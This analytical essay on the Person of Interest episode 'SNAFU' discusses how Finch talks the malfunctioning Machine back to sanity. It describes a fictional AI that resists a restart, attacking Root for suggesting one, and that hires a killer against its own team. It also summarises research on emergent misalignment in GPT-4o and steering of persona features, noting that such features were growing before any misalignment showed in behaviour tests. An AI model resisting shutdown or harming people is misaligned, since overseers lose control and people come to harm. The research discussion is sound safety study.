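Root's first idea is to restart the Machine in safe mode. That would stop the attacks and let Finch look for the fault in a system too stripped down to resist him. But the Machine would see it as another killing. It is reliving the 42 times Finch shut it down, and if it woke up with its memories still out of order, it would have a 43rd to relive. A restart also might not fix the fault, since the last one, on the new servers, fixed the mixed-up faces but not the lost sense of time.

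Root also suggests the other two options. According to TVmaze, she tells Finch to go for the root directory, the top folder of a computer's file system, from which someone with enough access can reach everything else. She expects the Machine to shut him out but trusts him to find a way in. If he can't, she says he should talk to it.

Before he can try either, they have to deal with Root's implant, because the Machine sends pain through it when Finch approaches the monitor. Root finds a canister of anaesthetic and teaches him to intubate her, putting a tube down her windpipe to keep her airway open. Once she is unconscious, she is no longer what The Workprint calls a "bargaining chip". The A.V. Club sees loyalty to the team in her decision, and trust in Finch, who is a programmer and not an anaesthetist. Hurting Root stops Finch only because he cares about her, which is an odd thing for the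 Machine to count on when it has marked him as a threat with a red box.

### Why Finch's first arguments fail

Finch first vouches for his friends while Root is still awake. When he insists that they help people, the Machine shows Root killing someone. He says she has changed, thanks to the Machine's own intervention, and it responds with more recent clips.

With Root unconscious, Finch overrides the lockout. This gets him at least partly inside the system, but he uses his access to find Laurie Granger on the surveillance feeds, and the Machine admits that it hired her. Oshiro admires the writers for then having Finch persuade the Machine, when they could have had him trick it for long enough to change its code.

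Finch asks the Machine to call Granger off, and it plays back his old lesson about victims and perpetrators. Finch then retracts the lesson, saying that things were clear to him then, but black and white have since dissolved into grey. He says that he was wrong, that he is no hero, and that he is sorry for everything. Person of Interest Wiki records the central lines: "there are no heroes; no villains. Just people doing the best they can."

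This is generous, but as a correction it goes too far. The Machine exists to find people who are about to commit murder, and Finch still wants it to find them. At that moment two hitmen are coming for Gerald Mancini, and Fusco shoots both in the knees. Finch comes closer to the correction he needs a little later, when he says there is good and bad in everyone. That lets the Machine condemn an act without permanently categorizing the person who did it.

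The Machine isn't persuaded yet. It brings up a feed of Reese, lists what he has done and says that certain things are unforgivable. Finch replies that Reese is "fighting hardest to be good." He calls Reese to warn him about who hired Granger, and the Machine cuts the feed. Finally, Finch promises never to hurt the Machine again, and it replies that he is hurting it now.

These appeals fail because they all depend on telling past, present and future apart. Saying that Root has changed compares her past with her present, an apology treats an act as past, and a promise is about the future. These distinctions mean little to a system on Day ℝ, where Root is still killing and Finch is still swinging the hammer as he apologizes. But the Machine's complaint that he is hurting it *now* prompts Finch to ask what day it is, and its answer shows him the fault.

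### The anchor in time

Finch realises that the numbers can give the Machine an anchor in time. He shows it a picture of every person it helped the team to save and explains what they did. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, he starts with Megan Tillman and ends with Grace, his former fiancée, whom the team rescued from Decima. Tillman was a doctor in the first season who planned to kill the man who had raped her sister, and Reese stopped her. She is a good choice for an AI that divides people into victims and perpetrators, because she was the perpetrator in her case and the team saved her as well as the man.

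The cases restore the order of events. Each has a beginning and an end, and the Machine took part in all of them by sending the numbers. Once it knows which case came first, it can sort other memories around them. For example, a clip in which Root is hunting for the Machine must be older than one in which she works for it. This gives the Machine the order of events but not their dates, though Finch adds that the numbers will help it count the days from now on. Finch himself doesn't seem to follow strict chronological order. Grace's rescue took place in season 3, and the team saved other people in season 4, so he has probably left her for last because she matters most to him.

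The list also puts back the good acts the Machine left out when it reviewed its friends. The scoring rule from the earlier examples shows why Finch needs to do this as well as restore the order. Under that rule, an act loses half its weight every two years, and the alarm goes off above 2. Suppose the imaginary man's 62 killings are four years old and his 80 rescues are two years old.

| What the system knows | Score | Alarm? |
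|---|---|---|
| Killings only, no dates | 62 | Yes |
| Killings only, with dates | 62 × 0.25 = 15.5 | Yes |
| Killings and rescues, no dates | 62 − 80 = −18 | No |
| Killings and rescues, with dates | 15.5 − (80 × 0.5) = −24.5 | No |

For someone like Reese, the rescues make the difference, though they do nothing for a case like Carlo Breda's.

Finch finishes by telling the Machine that saving lives "is a pure good". The Machine reassesses its data and again labels Finch as admin, Reese as primary asset and Root as analog interface. Then it apologizes. "We all do terrible things," Finch replies, in an exchange that SpoilerTV's reviewer quotes.

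Finch never claims that the rescues made the killings right, so the A.V. Club reads him too harshly when it takes his argument to be that the ends justify the means. Greig is closer when he writes that Finch wins by showing the Machine the team's good work rather than by proving that they are good people, since "even he isn't sure of that".

### Can Finch trust the result?

Finch chooses the evidence that is meant to clear him and his friends. After the Machine shows him only violence, he responds with photographs of people the team rescued. He leaves out those they failed to save, such as the four who died in season 2 when a virus delayed their numbers. A murderer with the same access and enough photographs could try to clear their own name this way.

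The episode offers some answers to this. The rescues happened, and the Machine should have its own footage to check them against. Finch also isn't hiding the killings, because the Machine has just played them to him. It ends up with a fuller record than it had before, one that includes both the rescues and the killings. Breaking in through the root directory could have been much worse, since Finch might have deleted the evidence or made himself admin again.

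The correction is also very fast. SpoilerTV's reviewer found it "far quicker" than he had expected and perhaps hoped for, though he forgave this because the season had only 13 episodes. The speed is more plausible for the Machine than it would be for a person, since Finch tells it in "If-Then-Else" that a second must be like an infinity to it. And if it had the right memories in the wrong order, a few fixed points might be enough to sort them, much as page numbers would sort a dropped manuscript. It is harder to explain why the Machine loses its fear of Finch so quickly, because he did shut it down 42 times, and learning when he did so doesn't change that.

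Finch's final check of the Machine is weak. At the picnic the next day, he says that it seems sane again. Early in the episode he had told Root that the numbers were how they would know whether it was working properly, but he takes down the photographs of the thirty without asking it to go through them again. He does have some other evidence. The Machine finds the real Grace, in Venice, and gives Root a new identity good enough for her to sit in Central Park without Samaritan noticing. The new identity is a serious test, since a mistake could have killed Root.

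Later episodes provide better evidence, but in them Finch breaks his promise, which The A.V. Club doubted he could keep. He closes the open system again, and in ".exe", the second-to-last episode, he releases a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. The Machine tells him that by breaking "this promise", very probably the one from "SNAFU", he will help keep a much larger one. It could have released the virus itself, but it leaves the choice to him. In "SNAFU" it attacked Root for suggesting a restart, and now it helps Finch carry out a plan that will kill it.

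### Retraining a language model

Researchers have repaired some badly behaved language models almost as quickly. These models had emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, among other things. When they asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

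To repair a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the researchers trained it briefly on good answers. They measured how often it gave malicious or unethical replies to 44 test questions. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, the rate fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

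The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had mostly stopped being malicious in general, but it was still more likely to write insecure code, the habit that led to the wider problem, than the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

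They also give a reason to distrust a check like Finch's, which is that a model can seem sane after something has begun to change inside it. They found a pattern of activity inside the model, which they call a "toxic persona", that is strong when the model imitates morally dubious characters. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this pattern was already growing, but the behaviour tests still showed no misalignment.

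In a later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted such patterns directly in four models whose weights are public. By turning single patterns down, they brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. Turning them up made well-behaved models misaligned in as many as 62% of cases, so the method's safety depends on who uses it.

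Finch corrects the Machine by giving it facts about its own past and leaving it to reconsider. Retraining a model or adjusting a pattern inside it is closer to going in through the root directory. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and adjusting a pattern interferes with its activity while it runs. Neither requires convincing the model of anything, and the health advice didn't tell it what it had got wrong. Finch's approach is more like turning on web search for Gemini 3, which then accepted that the year was 2025. Gemini's weights stayed the same, so it could have made the mistake again in a new conversation without search. The rebuilt Machine keeps its memories, which gives Finch's correction a better chance of lasting.

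### The killer it has already paid

The Machine changes its mind too late to stop Granger. Finch asks it to call her off, and it says that it paid her in advance. This excuse is slightly thin, because advance payment doesn't prevent a phone call. But with any system that acts on its conclusions this fast, a person can correct the belief behind an order and still be unable to recall the order.

He tells Reese, "John. Run for your life." Reese is out of ammunition and can't reach Fusco, who has left his phone in the car. Reese survives by getting behind Granger and taking her gun.

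### Jeff Blackwell

The other failure is human. Reese decides that Jeff Blackwell, the house painter, has straightened out his life since prison and that his number is another glitch. Finch wants more information before Reese leaves, but the Machine has just locked him in a subway car and there are other numbers to check.

Blackwell's original sentence was seven years, according to Person of Interest Wiki, and he got another five for stabbing a fellow inmate. Viewers learn this only six episodes later, in "Reassortment". Checking his prison record might have made Reese less sure of him, although the stabbing wouldn't have shown that he was planning anything now.

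At the end of "SNAFU", Mona recruits Blackwell for Samaritan by telling him that he needs a purpose and, more specifically, a job. Finch used the same words to recruit Reese in the series' first episode. Greig asks whether Samaritan has just hired its own version of Reese. The resemblance is close, since both men have killed and want a way to live with it, and much of what they become depends on who makes them an offer first.

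According to SpoilerTV's reviewer and the wiki, Samaritan labels Blackwell as its asset 704 in this scene. That makes much more sense than TVmaze's account, in which the Machine is watching and marks the two as threats. If TVmaze were right, the Machine would have seen the danger and told nobody, which would be a bad sign for the repair.

In "ShotSeeker", Samaritan sends Blackwell to fetch a hard drive, but Root gets to it first. In "Reassortment", Blackwell infects Fusco and a nurse with a deadly virus. Both survive, but the nurse has permanent kidney damage. In "The Day the World Went Away", he tries to shoot Finch from a rooftop but hits Root, who is driving, and she dies in hospital. He later stabs Fusco during an attack on the subway station. After Samaritan's defeat, Shaw tracks Blackwell down and shoots him.

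SpoilerTV's reviewer calls Blackwell's number legitimate, but the Machine may only have been lucky. Nobody had recruited Blackwell when it put him on the list, and it was treating old crimes as new ones, so his old killing would have been enough to get him listed. Or it may have noticed that Samaritan was interested in him. Person of Interest Wiki mentions Samaritan agents among the thirty, which gives this second explanation some support.

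Either way, Reese distrusted the list too broadly. If Mancini, Granger and Blackwell are the only three who mattered, the list was right one time in ten. That is terrible by the Machine's usual standards, but far better than picking New Yorkers at random. Reese was right to doubt each name, but a one-in-ten chance of a murder was still worth a second visit. He isn't the only one to blame for Root's death. Finch could have asked the repaired Machine about Blackwell before taking down his photograph. Root herself met Blackwell in "ShotSeeker", told him he was working for Samaritan, and left.

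The academic critics of the series focus more on how trustingly it portrays its AI than on Reese's mistakes. In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, Grondin and Hogue (2023) argue that the series feeds the hype about big data as a cure for everything and makes surveillance seem ordinary. They think it could have examined the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but fails to because it is uncritical about AI's ability to detect security risks. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* similarly argues that the series fetishises the data mining that lets its heroes rescue people, although the article doesn't find the show's picture of inescapable surveillance comforting.

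"SNAFU" is a partial exception, since most of the list is useless and the Machine nearly gets Reese killed. But Blackwell's story supports Grondin and Hogue. The broken Machine is right about Blackwell and Reese, who went to check, is wrong, so a viewer could easily decide that Reese should have trusted it more. The episode also treats oversight of the Machine casually. Finch built it, he is one of the people it accused, and he alone decides that it is fit to go back to work. Root, the only other person in the room who understands it, is unconscious while he persuades it, and at the picnic she asks him to leave the system open.
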